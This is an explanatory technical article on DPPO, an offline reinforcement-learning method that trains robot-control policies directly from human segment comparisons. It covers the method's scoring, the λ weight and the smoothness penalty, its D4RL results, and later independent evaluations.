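# Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization (DPPO): learning a policy from comparisons without a reward model

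## Learning from preferences, and the problem DPPO addresses

Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization (DPPO) is a machine-learning algorithm that trains a controller, such as the software that moves a robot, from human judgements about which of two recorded behaviours is better. An, Lee and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

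DPPO is a preference-based reinforcement learning algorithm. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect a larger total. Someone has to write the formula for the reward, which is often the hard part. A formula for stable walking has to combine speed, energy use and an upright torso, which takes effort and expertise, as Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) point out in *Preference Transformer*. Comparing two attempts at walking is much easier, so preference-based methods collect comparisons and try to learn from them.

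### Segments, labels and a fixed recording

Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop to the right without falling, is a standard test case. At each moment the robot is in a state (the positions and speeds of its joints) and takes an action (the forces its motors apply). A policy is the rule, here a neural network, that chooses an action in each state. A segment is a short stretch of recorded states and actions:

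$$\sigma = \big((s_1,a_1),\,(s_2,a_2),\,\ldots,\,(s_H,a_H)\big)$$

In the data that Kim and colleagues collected, each segment lasts $H = 100$ steps, or three seconds of video. A person watches two segments, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, and gives a label $y$ of 1 if $\sigma^1$ is better, 0 if $\sigma^0$ is better, and 0.5 if they cannot decide. For Hopper, the written instructions were to prefer the robot that moved further to the right while using little energy. Labellers were also told to mark down a robot that landed unsteadily, even if it had travelled further, so one bad landing can decide the label for all 100 steps.

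DPPO works offline, so it learns from behaviour recorded beforehand and cannot try new actions to see what happens. The labels cover only a small part of this data. Kim and colleagues did the labelling themselves, comparing 500 pairs of segments from a Hopper recording produced by a partly trained policy and 100 pairs from another that included expert runs. Such recordings run to at least 100,000 steps and contain tens of thousands of overlapping segments, which form far more pairs than anyone could watch. A learning method has to generalise from a few hundred judgements to the rest of the data.

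### The usual method: first a reward, then a policy

Most earlier work does this in two steps. The first step fits a reward model, a network $\hat r(s,a)$ that gives each recorded step a number. Nobody labelled single steps, so the method needs an assumption that ties step rewards to judgements about whole segments. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Applied to segments, it makes the probability of preferring $\sigma^1$ depend on the summed rewards:

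$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\right)+\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^0_t,a^0_t)\right)}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. If the rewards in $\sigma^1$ add up to 3 and those in $\sigma^0$ add up to 1, the formula gives a probability of about 0.88 that a person prefers $\sigma^1$. If the sums are equal, the probability is 0.5.

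Training then adjusts $\hat r$ to reduce the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how badly predicted probabilities fit the labels:

$$\mathcal L = -\,\mathbb E\Big[(1-y)\log P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] + y\log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0]\Big]$$

For a prediction of 0.88, the loss on this pair is about 0.13 if the person preferred $\sigma^1$ and about 2.13 if the person preferred $\sigma^0$. A tied pair pulls the prediction towards 0.5, where its loss is smallest.

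In the second step, the fitted model assigns a reward to every time step in the recorded data, including those in segments that nobody compared. An off-the-shelf offline algorithm then trains a policy on these rewards as if they were real. The DPPO experiments repeatedly use two such algorithms. Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) estimates future reward only for recorded actions and trains the policy to favour the better ones. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) also estimates the value of unrecorded actions, but lowers those estimates to discourage the policy from choosing them.

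An and colleagues mainly compare DPPO with a version of this method that uses Preference Transformer followed by IQL. Preference Transformer drops two assumptions in the formula above: that a step's reward depends only on the current state and action, and that people give every step equal weight when adding them up. It replaces the plain sum with $\sum_t w_t \hat r_t$. The reward $\hat r_t$ can depend on everything in the segment up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment, so a fall can count for more than an uneventful stride. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, computes both. If every weight is 1 and the history makes no difference, the formula reduces to the standard one.

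In the second step, Kim and colleagues pass only the rewards $\hat r_t$ to IQL. They use the weights to help explain the labels in the first step but not to train the policy, which they list as future work.

### Why a reward model may be the wrong thing to learn

An and colleagues argue that preferences alone, especially human ones, rarely yield an accurate reward model. One reason is that people tend to judge an experience by its most striking moments, a finding both groups take from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. A viewer may judge a three-second clip of a robot hopping by the half-second in which it stumbles, whereas the equal-weight sum counts every moment the same.

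Kim and colleagues had already gathered evidence on that point by comparing their own labels with those of a "scripted teacher", a program that always picks the segment with the larger sum of true task rewards. They found frequent disagreement on every task. In one pair from a maze task, the program picked the segment in which a four-legged robot was nearer the goal but had flipped onto its back. The human preferred the segment in which the robot was still on its feet. This is strong evidence against the plain sum, but much weaker evidence against Preference Transformer, whose weights are meant to handle such cases.

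A second difficulty, which remains even if the weights are right, is that a label on a segment does not determine the rewards of the steps inside it. An and colleagues say only that it is unclear how to extract those rewards. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) make the full argument in *PAWS*, a later preference-learning method. If the rewards in a three-step segment sum to 6, they could be 2, 2, 2 or 0, 0, 6 or 9, 0, −3, and the Bradley-Terry probability would be the same. But a policy has to choose an action at every step, and it would learn quite different things from each split. The reward model is trained on whole segments, while policy learning relies on its rewards for single steps, which were never checked.

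A simpler ambiguity concerns the overall level of the reward. Because the segments are equally long, adding the same constant to every step changes both sums by the same amount, and the constant cancels. But in Hopper, a run ends when the robot falls, so a large positive constant makes it worthwhile to stand still, and a large negative one makes it worthwhile to fall at once. Kim and colleagues rescale the learned rewards before running IQL, which sets the level by convention rather than from the labels. More labels reduce the first kind of ambiguity, since one function has to fit every pair, but a few hundred pairs probably leave much of it.

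An and colleagues also checked the learned reward directly by plotting it against the benchmark's true reward on Hopper, and the fit was poor. The poor fit alone doesn't show that the model failed to learn the labellers' preferences, because those preferences differ from the true reward. Hopper's true reward combines forward speed, a penalty for effort and a bonus for not falling, while the labellers were instructed to mark down unsteady landings. Even a model that captured their judgements perfectly would differ somewhat from the true reward.

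Other evidence supports using reward models. Kim and colleagues traced the learned reward through two segments of the maze task and found that it rose as the robot neared the goal and dropped when the robot flipped over. Two segments are weak evidence, but stronger evidence comes from their experiments on Hopper and a two-legged walker, where IQL did almost as well on average with Preference Transformer's rewards as with the true ones. A reward model can evidently be wrong in detail and still train a good policy. The argument against reward models is therefore a reason to expect problems, but how serious they are depends on the task and the number of labels.

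DPPO avoids step rewards by using its preference predictor, a learned model of human judgement, only to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer. Taranovic and colleagues keep a step-by-step estimate but use only its total over each segment to update the policy. They list DPPO among the methods that avoid having to divide credit between steps, but add that such methods struggle on tasks that need complex reasoning and when preference data are scarce. If the second limitation applies to DPPO, it is a problem because the algorithm is meant to work from a few hundred labels.

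### Other algorithms with the same acronym

Several unrelated algorithms are also called DPPO, but they use a reward. They all build on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used method that raises a policy's reward while limiting how far each update can move it. The oldest is Distributed PPO, which Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) used in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* to spread PPO's work across many computers in parallel. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (Ren, Lidard and colleagues, 2024) uses PPO and a task reward to improve robot policies that produce each action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. For language models, *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization. PPO measures how far the model has moved using only the probability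 of the token (word or word fragment) it produced, while the divergence method estimates the change in the whole distribution of possible tokens. *Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to image and video generators. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) also uses "DPPO" for the divergence method, so the acronym may refer to that algorithm in recent work on language models.

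### From returns to preferences

An, Lee and colleagues posted the first version of the DPPO paper on 30 January 2023 as *Designing an Offline Reinforcement Learning Objective from Scratch*, and called the method DOS, after the title. DOS used no human labels and learned from recorded runs whose true returns (the total reward over a run) were known. It started from two requirements. A good offline policy should be closer to a run with a high return than to a run with a low one, and it should not stray too far from the recorded runs.

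DPPO turns the first requirement into a score that a computer can maximise. It measures the average gap between the actions a policy would take and the recorded actions, and the score rises when this gap is smaller for the better run of a pair than for the worse one. The form of the score comes from contrastive learning, which trains a network by pulling it towards one example and away from another. DPPO meets the second requirement with a weight λ, between 0 and 1, that softens the push away from the worse run.

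By 27 October 2023 the paper had been retitled *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. This version kept the distance, the contrastive score and λ, but replaced whole runs with segments and known returns with predicted human preferences.

The later version omits two parts of the January version. The first was a correction for imbalanced data. A typical Hopper dataset consists mostly of poor runs with a few good ones, so without a correction, most of the score's comparisons are between two poor runs. An and colleagues had given more weight to runs with rare returns, which requires knowing the returns. The second was using the score to rank trained policies without running them. Across nine locomotion datasets, the score's rankings had an average correlation of 0.62 with the true order, compared with 0.22 for SOPR-T, an earlier method built for that purpose.

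The change in supervision made the task harder as well as more realistic. In the January version, the better run in each pair was already known. In the October version, a network trained on a few hundred labels predicts which segment is better, and the policy learns from these predictions even when they are wrong.

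## How DPPO scores and trains a policy

DPPO trains two neural networks, first a preference predictor and then a policy. The policy learns by maximising a preference score. This score works the same way wherever the labels come from, but it is easiest to understand for a pair that a person has labelled directly.

### The distance between a policy and a segment

To score a policy, An and colleagues first measure its distance from each segment, which is the average gap between the actions it would choose in the segment's states and the recorded actions:

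$$d(\pi,\sigma)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\tilde a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)}\big[\lVert \tilde a-a_t\rVert_2\big]$$

The gap is the straight-line (L2) distance. An action in Hopper is a list of three motor commands, so if the policy would choose (0.5, 0, 0) and the recorded action is (0.1, 0.3, 0), the gap is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. The expectation covers policies that choose actions partly at random. An and colleagues found that such policies performed no differently from deterministic ones in their control tasks, and used a deterministic policy, for which each term is the distance between the policy's action and the recorded one.

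A computer can calculate this distance from the recording without running the simulator. But it covers only the recorded states. A policy that is slightly off at every step can drift into states outside the recording, where a small distance does not guarantee good behaviour.

### The preference score and λ

Let $d_0$ be the policy's distance from the preferred segment and $d_1$ its distance from the rejected one. The score for the pair is

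$$s=\log\frac{e^{-d_0}}{e^{-d_0}+e^{-\lambda d_1}}=-\log\!\big(1+e^{\,d_0-\lambda d_1}\big)$$

At λ = 1 the fraction has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, with negative distances in place of summed rewards. The score is always negative and rises towards zero as the policy moves closer to the preferred segment or further from the rejected one. DPPO adjusts the policy to maximise the average score over many pairs.

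The weight λ deals with a weakness of the plain score. At λ = 1 only the difference $d_0-d_1$ matters, so a policy can move away from both segments by the same amount and lose nothing. It could end up choosing actions unlike anything in the recording, including the behaviour people liked. With λ below 1, adding an amount α to both distances raises the exponent by (1 − λ)α, and the score falls. For a policy with $d_0$ = 0.4 and $d_1$ = 1.0, adding 1 to both distances has this effect:

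| Distances | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $d_0$ = 0.4, $d_1$ = 1.0 | −0.44 | −0.64 |
| $d_0$ = 1.4, $d_1$ = 2.0 | −0.44 | −0.91 |

An and colleagues explain the weakness with an approximation that appears to lack a minus sign. They simplify the λ = 1 score to max{0, $d_0-d_1$}, but the exact score can never be positive. In the exact expression, $-d_0-\log(e^{-d_0}+e^{-d_1})$, the logarithm is roughly the larger of $-d_0$ and $-d_1$. The correct approximation is therefore

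$$s\approx-\max\{0,\;d_0-d_1\}$$

If the policy is 3 units closer to the rejected segment, the exact score is −3.05. The corrected approximation gives −3, but the printed one gives +3. This sign error doesn't affect the algorithm, which uses the exact score, and the argument about equal rises holds with either sign.

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) adopted λ in *Contrastive Preference Learning* for their method, CPL, which uses the probabilities of recorded actions instead of distances. They proved that if two comparisons have the same loss at λ = 1, a λ below 1 gives the lower loss to the comparison whose recorded actions are more probable under the policy. Using a λ below 1 performed best among the ways they tried to keep a policy near its data.

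### How the score moves the policy

The gradients of the score give the strength of the pull towards the preferred segment and of the push away from the rejected one:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial d_0}=-w,\qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial d_1}=\lambda w,\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda d_1-d_0}}$$

The factor $w$ is a sigmoid, so it always lies between 0 and 1. It is large when the policy is far from the preferred segment, so pairs that the policy already handles well get less weight. The push is always λ times the pull. In the table's first row, the pull is 0.48 and, with λ = 0.5, the push is 0.24. In the second row, where the policy has moved away from both segments, they rise to 0.60 and 0.30.

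An example with a single motor shows what λ does. Suppose both segments pass through the same state, where the recorded command is 0.2 in the preferred segment and −0.6 in the rejected one. Between those values, the pull towards the preferred command and the push away from the rejected one both move the policy's command up towards 0.2. Above 0.2 they oppose each other. Because the distance is not squared, the gap to each recorded command affects the strength of the pull and push only through their shared factor $w$. At λ = 1 they cancel exactly, so nothing brings the command back from 0.9 to 0.2. At λ = 0.5 the pull is twice as strong as the push, so the command settles at 0.2.

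### Imitation weighted by rank

Two segments seldom pass through the same state, but each segment takes part in many comparisons, as the preferred one in some and the rejected one in others. A short calculation, which does not come from An and colleagues, shows the combined effect. Suppose a segment beats a share $p$ of the others, and treat the factor $w$ as equal in every comparison. The segment then attracts the policy with weight 1 in a share $p$ of its comparisons and repels it with weight λ in the rest. Its net imitation weight is

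$$p-\lambda(1-p)$$

This is positive whenever $p$ is above λ/(1 + λ).

| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the best segment ($p$ = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of the middle segment ($p$ = 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Weight of the worst segment ($p$ = 0) | −1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Share of segments with negative weight | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/11 |

At λ = 0.5, the policy imitates all but roughly the bottom third of segments, and at λ = 0.1, all but the bottom eleventh. DPPO resembles behaviour cloning (imitation of everything in the recording), but with each segment weighted by its rank and the worst ones weighted negatively. Training on the worst segments doesn't directly show the policy what to do instead, so it has to generalise from similar states in better segments.

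Treating the factors $w$ as equal is a rough approximation. Suppose the policy's distance is 1.0 from a poor segment and 0.4 from the segments that the poor one is compared with. At λ = 0.5, $w$ is 0.69 when the poor segment wins and 0.48 when it loses, which lowers the break-even rank from a third to about a quarter. As the policy moves away from a bad segment, the push from that segment weakens, so the negative weights are less extreme than those in the table.

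An and colleagues compare DPPO with behaviour cloning on two segments of a two-legged walker. The cloned policy copied the behaviour in both the preferred and the rejected segment, while the DPPO policy avoided the behaviour in the rejected one. This is only an illustration, since the two segments were selected, but the pattern is what we would expect from the weights.

### Training the predictor

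An and colleagues add the predictor so that the policy can learn from the rest of the recording as well as from the few hundred pairs that people labelled. Without it, the policy could still learn by maximising the score on those pairs alone. Their full procedure, Algorithm 1, trains the predictor to completion and then trains the policy with the predictor fixed. The code released with *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* runs the two stages as separate commands.

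The predictor is a small transformer adapted from Preference Transformer. Kim and colleagues needed a reward for every step, so their network reduces each step to a single number. An and colleagues remove that restriction, along with the layer that computes the importance weights. Their network produces a list of 256 numbers for each step, combines the lists across the segment and passes the result through a final layer that produces what they call a preference score (a different quantity from the score that the policy maximises). The training loss has two parts:

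$$\ell=\underbrace{-\mathbb E\Big[(1-y)\log \hat P[\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1]+y\log \hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0]\Big]}_{\text{labelled pairs}}+\;\nu\,\underbrace{\mathbb E\Big[\big(\hat P[\sigma\succ\sigma']-0.5\big)^2\Big]}_{\text{shifted segments}}$$

The left-hand part is the cross-entropy loss used for reward models, applied directly to the predicted preference $\hat P$.

The right-hand part is the smoothness penalty, which needs no labels. It takes a segment σ from the recording and another segment σ′ from the same run, starting a few steps earlier or later. A person could hardly tell the two apart, so the penalty is zero when the prediction is 0.5, meaning no preference, and grows as the prediction moves away from 0.5. An and colleagues added the penalty after comparing each segment of a run with the one starting one step later. Without it, the predicted preference could change greatly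 between almost identical segments.

The setting $m$ controls the size of the shift, and two versions of *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* define it differently. The version of 8 October 2023 draws the shift uniformly between −$m$ and $m$. Another version draws it from a normal distribution with standard deviation $m$, which fits the name of the option in the code, "smooth_sigma". With $m$ = 20 and segments of 100 steps, the uniform version always leaves an overlap of at least 80 steps, but about a third of the normal version's shifts exceed 20 steps and so leave less. Larger shifts make the penalty harder to justify. If a robot falls in the last 15 steps of one segment and the other segment ends just before the fall, a person would have a clear preference, and the penalty would train the predictor to ignore it.

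### From predictions to a policy

Once the predictor is trained, DPPO repeatedly samples pairs of segments from the unlabelled recording. The predictor labels one segment in each pair as preferred, and DPPO adjusts the policy slightly to raise its preference score. The labels are hard, meaning that any prediction above 0.5 counts as a definite preference, so 0.51 has the same effect as 0.99. The smoothness penalty therefore affects the policy only where it moves a prediction across 0.5, not where it just moves one closer to 0.5.

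The published labelling rule appears to be reversed. It sets the label to 1 when the predicted probability that $\sigma^0$ is better exceeds 0.5, but elsewhere in the paper a label of 1 means that $\sigma^1$ is better. Taken literally, it would train the policy to imitate the segments the predictor rejects. The rule consistent with the rest of the method is

$$\hat y=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0]>0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

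The reversed rule is probably a misprint, because the good results that An and colleagues report would be hard to explain if their code had used it.

In the control experiments, the predictor trains for 10,000 updates and the policy, a network with two layers of 256 units, trains for one million. An and colleagues use ν = 1 and $m$ = 20 on every task, but vary λ. They set λ to 0.5 for the Gym tasks, in which simulated robots such as Hopper have to move forward. It is 0.1 for Adroit pen, in which a robotic hand manipulates a pen, and for Kitchen, in which a robot arm does a series of household tasks. They don't explain the difference, but one plausible reason is that the pen and Kitchen recordings contain human demonstrations, so fewer segments should get a negative weight.

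### What "without reward modeling" means

Unlike the usual method, DPPO never assigns a reward to a single step or estimates future reward, so it needs neither IQL nor CQL. But it still trains a model of human preferences, which then labels the data for the policy (Srinivasan and Knottenbelt, 2025, *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning*).

Whether the predictor is itself a kind of reward model depends partly on whether it scores each segment separately and compares the scores, or processes the two segments together. An and colleagues never state the formula for the control tasks, but they describe a network that combines the steps of a segment into one "preference score", which suggests separate scores. In their language-model experiment, they use the predictor's output for a single text as the reward for PPO, so there it is a reward model in the ordinary sense.

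Hejna and colleagues, who reused the DPPO predictor in some of their own tests, argue that it is not a reward function because it takes an entire segment as input rather than a single state and action. That definition is reasonable for control tasks, but the predictor still gives each segment its own score, as a reward model does for each step. "Without step rewards" would therefore describe DPPO more exactly than "without reward modeling".

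The distinction still matters in practice because the policy uses only the order of the segments. Adding a constant to every segment's score, or doubling every score, would leave all the labels unchanged. DPPO therefore doesn't have to set the reward's overall level, which can make a Hopper policy learn to stand still or fall if set badly. It also doesn't have to divide a segment's total into rewards for its steps.

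DPPO still has to decide which actions to imitate, and the distance treats all the actions in a segment alike. If a robot stumbles once in a 100-step segment and the segment loses the comparison, the policy moves away from all 100 actions. Overlapping segments partly correct this. Under the same simplification as the rank calculation, a step's weight is the average weight of the segments that contain it. Suppose that λ is 0.5, that segments containing the stumble beat 10% of the others, and that the rest of the run's segments beat 80%. The stumble gets a weight of −0.35. A good step taken 70 steps earlier shares 30 of its 100 segments with the stumble, so its weight is 0.385 and the policy imitates it. But every step within about 33 steps of the stumble gets a negative weight, even if the action was good. DPPO can therefore locate a mistake only approximately, although similar steps in other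 runs may help.

Without estimates of future reward, DPPO counts a consequence only if it falls within the same segment or a labeller could foresee it. IQL and CQL use those estimates to credit an action for something that happens much later in the run. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt add that methods based on paired recordings cannot evaluate actions outside the data. DPPO can favour the better of the recorded actions, but it cannot discover that an unrecorded action would be better still.

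### Wrong labels and discarded confidence

An and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm does not model label noise, which human judgements are likely to contain. In the rank calculation, random errors weaken the method without reversing it. If the predictor picks the wrong winner at random in 20% of comparisons, at λ = 0.5 the weight of the best segment falls from 1 to 0.7 and that of the worst rises from −0.5 to −0.2. If the predictor does no better than chance, every segment gets a weight of 0.25 and DPPO becomes behaviour cloning.

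Systematic errors are more dangerous. If the predictor scores each segment separately, one wrong score skews every comparison involving that segment. For example, a predictor that overrated standing still would rank such segments too high throughout the recording, and sampling more pairs would not correct the error.

The other limit An and colleagues acknowledge is that DPPO doesn't use the predictor's confidence when training the policy. Suppose the predictor gives a segment a 60% chance of beating each of the others. With hard labels, the segment wins every comparison and gets the maximum weight of 1. Weighting each outcome by its predicted probability would give it 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. They left confidence out because DPPO already performed well against the methods they compared it with, and they suggest exploring it in later research.

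## Results on simulated control tasks

An and colleagues tested DPPO on ten datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded control data for comparing offline methods. D4RL scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. They trained every method five times on each dataset with different random seeds, ran each trained policy for ten episodes and averaged the results.

Six datasets come from Gym, two each for Hopper, the two-legged walker and HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner). A medium-replay recording contains everything a policy did while learning to perform moderately well, including its early failures. A medium-expert recording combines runs by a moderately good policy with runs by an expert. The other four datasets are two each for Adroit pen and Kitchen.

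Each dataset came with 100 to 500 human labels. An and colleagues used labels published by Kim and colleagues for Hopper, the walker and the pen, and labelled HalfCheetah and Kitchen themselves. Doing their own labelling could have introduced bias, although DPPO and the methods it was compared with trained on the same labels. In Kitchen, they preferred the arm that had completed more of the required chores in the right order. The task's own reward measures nearly the same thing, so these labels should suit a reward model better than most human judgements would.

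The table compares DPPO with Preference Transformer followed by IQL. IQL with the true rewards is a reference, since it has information the other two lack. The medium-replay and medium-expert rows each average the published scores for three datasets.

| Datasets | DPPO | Preference Transformer + IQL | IQL with true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym, all six | 78.8 | 67.8 | 82.7 |
| Gym, medium-replay | 55.0 | 48.4 | 73.2 |
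| Gym, medium-expert | 102.8 | 87.1 | 92.3 |
| Adroit pen | 75.7 | 48.0 | 52.6 |
| Kitchen | 51.0 | 44.1 | 54.7 |

DPPO beats Preference Transformer on average in every group. An and colleagues describe its Gym performance as similar to that of methods trained on true rewards, which is true only of the overall average. On medium-expert data, DPPO does at least as well as IQL and CQL with true rewards (CQL averages 100.2). On medium-replay data, it trails IQL by 18 points and CQL by 15.

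The two Hopper datasets account for about four-fifths of DPPO's Gym lead over Preference Transformer. On Hopper medium-expert, DPPO scored 107.2 with a standard deviation of 5.2 across seeds, while Preference Transformer scored 67.8 with a standard deviation of 32.3. DPPO's consistency is useful because someone who has only preference labels can't easily tell which of five trained policies is the good one. On Hopper medium-replay, DPPO leads by 13.5 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 12, so five seeds are too few to establish a lead.

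### How strong were the rival methods?

Preference Transformer did worse here than in Kim and colleagues' own tests, where its rewards worked almost as well as the true ones on the Hopper and walker tasks. When An and colleagues reran it on those tasks, policies trained on its rewards averaged 70.2, compared with 91.7 for the true rewards. One likely cause is that they used only 100 of the 500 available labels for walker medium-replay, which they considered enough for reasonable performance. Preference Transformer averaged 43.3 on that dataset, with a standard deviation of 39.8. DPPO averages 85.0 across the four Hopper and walker datasets, so it probably would not have led on them if the rerun had matched the original finding.

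An and colleagues also compared DPPO with two forms of selective imitation on the pen and Kitchen tasks. Filtered cloning copies only the 10% of runs with the highest total reward, as estimated by Preference Transformer. RvS learns to produce actions that fit a requested return. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* states that DPPO beats both on all tasks, but its results show filtered cloning ahead on one Kitchen dataset, kitchen-partial, by 53.4 to 49.4. That difference is well within the noise, so it is fairer to call it a tie. Across both Kitchen datasets, DPPO averages 51.0 and filtered cloning 47.2.

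An and colleagues also added their smoothness penalty to Preference Transformer's reward model and ran IQL again. Its Kitchen average rose from 44.1 to 49.4, which removes most of DPPO's lead there. (The published scores and standard deviations are identical for the two Kitchen datasets, so one set may be a copying error.) On the pen tasks the average rose only from 48.0 to 51.8, still far below DPPO's 75.7. An and colleagues conclude that learning the policy directly from preferences is critical. The pen results support that, but the Kitchen results suggest that much of the gain came from a smoother predictor.

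### The pen tasks and the number of actions

The pen results are the most striking in the paper, since DPPO beats even IQL with true rewards by 23 points. To explain the gap, An and colleagues conjecture that methods which estimate the value of actions struggle with the robotic hand because it takes 24 motor commands at every step, compared with 3 to 9 in the other tasks.

A simpler explanation is that imitation works well on these recordings, which include human demonstrations. At the λ of 0.1 used here, DPPO is close to plain behaviour cloning. Cloning all the runs would test this explanation, but the paper reports no such experiment. Filtered cloning averaged only 28.4 on the pen tasks, but that doesn't rule the explanation out, because discarding 90% of the runs may leave too little to copy.

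Later work also counts against the conjecture. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) introduced FB-PbRL, which estimates action values. It learns from unlabelled data which states each action tends to lead to, then uses preferences to learn which of those states are desirable. With human labels on the same two pen tasks, it scored 70.2 and 89.0, compared with the 76.3 and 75.1 published for DPPO. Value estimates can therefore work with 24 commands, although IQL and CQL may still handle that many badly.

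### Changing the settings and the labels

An and colleagues tested λ at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and ν at 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, on a single dataset, Hopper medium-replay. They report that both terms matter for high performance but that their exact strength matters much less. They did not test λ = 0, which would remove the push away from rejected segments, so it is unclear how much that push contributes beyond imitating the preferred segments.

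They also varied the number of labels, from 100 to 500 on Hopper medium-replay and from 10 to 100 on Hopper medium-expert. DPPO had the higher average at every label count. With 200 labels on the medium-replay data, Preference Transformer produced a policy that stood still, a failure that a badly set reward level can cause in Hopper. These results are evidence that DPPO does not need more labels than reward-based methods, at least on Hopper.

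In another test, a scripted teacher replaced the human labellers, and DPPO still had the best average in all three groups of tasks. Scripted labels follow the sum of step rewards exactly, so this lead can't come from the ways human judgements depart from that sum. It might instead come from the difficulty of dividing a segment's total reward among its steps, or from a weakness in the rival methods as An and colleagues ran them.

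Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization leaves out AntMaze, a popular D4RL maze task, because the task's recordings use random goals while its test environment always uses the same one. Correcting this mismatch lowered IQL's score on one maze from 62.0 to 1.5.

### Can D4RL measure preference learning?

A broader objection is that a method can score well on some D4RL datasets without learning what people want. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) reports that offline algorithms can produce good D4RL policies even if every reward is zero, random or the negative of the true one. This problem led Choi, Jung and colleagues to build new datasets in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

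This is because these algorithms are pessimistic about anything the recording doesn't cover. In Hopper, a run ends when the robot falls, so the recording doesn't show what happens afterwards. A pessimistic algorithm avoids actions that lead there and so learns to stay upright, whatever the rewards. A high score may therefore reflect the recording and the algorithm's pessimism more than the quality of the learned reward.

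This effect applies directly to Preference Transformer followed by IQL, so it may have helped that method in the 2023 tests. It could not have helped DPPO, which makes no estimates of the future that could be pessimistic.

DPPO can benefit from a good recording in a different way: even with a predictor no better than chance, it would match behaviour cloning on that data, which could score quite high on a medium-expert recording. Without a test of plain cloning or random labels on the Gym tasks, we can't say how much of DPPO's score of 102.8 came from the preferences. DPPO should tolerate reversed labels less well than IQL tolerates reversed rewards, because reversed labels would make it imitate the worst segments most strongly. Its good scores do suggest that the predictor ranked segments in roughly the right order.

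### Tests by other groups

Three other groups have run DPPO on their own datasets. Each was proposing a rival method, so it had more reason to tune that method than DPPO. An and colleagues likewise had more reason to tune DPPO than Preference Transformer, so their results for Preference Transformer call for the same caution.

Choi and colleagues used Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button or opening a drawer. They built medium-replay recordings for eight tasks and checked that wrong rewards gave poor results on them. A scripted teacher compared 500 pairs of 25-step segments. Their own method, LiRE, also uses 500 comparisons, but it places each new segment in a ranked list by comparing it with segments already there, so one comparison implies the order of many other pairs. The table gives average success rates over the eight tasks.

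| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| IQL with every reward set to zero | 10% |
| DPPO | 15% |
| Plain reward model + IQL | 40% |
| Preference Transformer + IQL | 41% |
| LiRE + IQL | 75% |
| IQL with true rewards | 86% |

The plain reward model is the fairest comparison for DPPO, because both learned from independently sampled pairs. DPPO did far worse than the plain reward model and only slightly better than IQL with no reward information. Doubling the labels to 1,000 raised DPPO's average by less than one percentage point, so a shortage of labels was probably not the main problem.

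The settings may partly explain this. Choi and colleagues kept the smoothness shift $m$ at 20, the value An and colleagues chose for 100-step segments. With 25-step segments and a normally distributed shift, about a fifth of the "overlapping" pairs would not overlap. The penalty would then train the predictor to treat quite separate pieces of behaviour as equivalent. Choi and colleagues also list 250,000 policy updates, a quarter of the number in the original experiments.

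On the medium-expert data, DPPO had the highest success rate of the preference-based methods on one task, closing a box, with 41% against 25% for LiRE. But it succeeded only 12% of the time on a sweeping task and 8% on hammering, compared with 60% and 50% for LiRE.

Yang and colleagues tested DPPO on 16 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated robots, with 2,000 scripted comparisons. The recordings came from a program that explored unfamiliar states instead of attempting the tasks, so they contain little good behaviour. Scores can reach about 1,000. DPPO averaged 309 on the four tasks with a four-legged robot and 16 on four tasks of steering a point to a goal, the lowest of any method in both groups. Yang and colleagues' method averaged 847 and 571. On the two-legged walker, DPPO scored 242, about as low as the four other existing methods, which averaged between 232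 and 254.

DPPO did still worse in Taranovic and colleagues' tests of PAWS. On ten Meta-World tasks with 500 labels, DPPO averaged 14% success, compared with 57% for behaviour cloning and 78% for PAWS. On Sweep Into, in which the arm sweeps an object into an opening, DPPO succeeded 9% of the time and behaviour cloning 58%. DPPO came last on every Meta-World and locomotion task. However, they ran it without the large unlabelled dataset that its second stage needs, so these results are weak evidence of how well it works when used as intended.

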